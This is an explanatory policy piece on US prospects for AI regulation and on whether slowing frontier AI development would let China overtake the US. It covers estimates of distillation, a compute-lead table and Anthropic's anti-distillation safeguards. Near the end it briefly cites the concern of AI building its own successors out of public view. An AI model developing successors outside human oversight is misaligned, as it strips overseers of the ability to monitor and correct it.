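Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation of AI. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need the support of up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development, but Wiblin expects an override to be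 hard.

### How China might respond

The most common objection to pacing is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, breaks this counterfactual claim into parts that can be estimated separately. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies stay that close partly by training on the output of American models, which is called distillation, and by buying specialised data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Without it, Chinese models would be about 13 or 14 months behind.

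Much of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation would then let the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. Both the 13-month and 6.5-month figures are uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at nine to one, and there is little evidence about distillation.

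As a rough calculation, if 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months and each doubling counts equally, one doubling adds 3.25 months to the lead. If American companies cut the share of their computing used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent while Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage in research computing would shrink by a factor of 3.3. The last two columns make different assumptions about drafting.

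| American advantage in research computing | Lead without drafting, months | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times, no pacing | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 16 times, cut to 4.8 by pacing | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 times, no pacing | 10.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 9 times, cut to 2.7 by pacing | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0 |

The final figure is zero because Chinese companies can't overtake American companies by following their advances. To get ahead, they would have to make advances themselves, with less computing power than the Americans have.

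These results broadly agree with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose much of its lead under restrictions on computing, but probably not all of it. They also show that little of the lead would remain under less favourable assumptions. The calculation does not include changes over time. The lead would shrink gradually after the cut, and it could shrink further if China acquired more chips.

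If American companies instead delayed the release of each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. The American companies would keep improving their models and could use them internally, so this wouldn't be pacing in the strict sense. The delay would give them more time for safety tests but wouldn't address the danger that worries Amodei most, AI building its own successors out of public view.

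ChinaTalk's analysis gives good reason to doubt that a modest American slowdown would automatically hand the lead to China. It is less useful for estimating how many months the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because that depends mostly on how much Chinese developers gain from drafting behind American ones. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find workarounds. If the safeguards hold and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, the estimates that give drafting a large role will look more credible, and a slowdown will seem less of a risk to the American lead.
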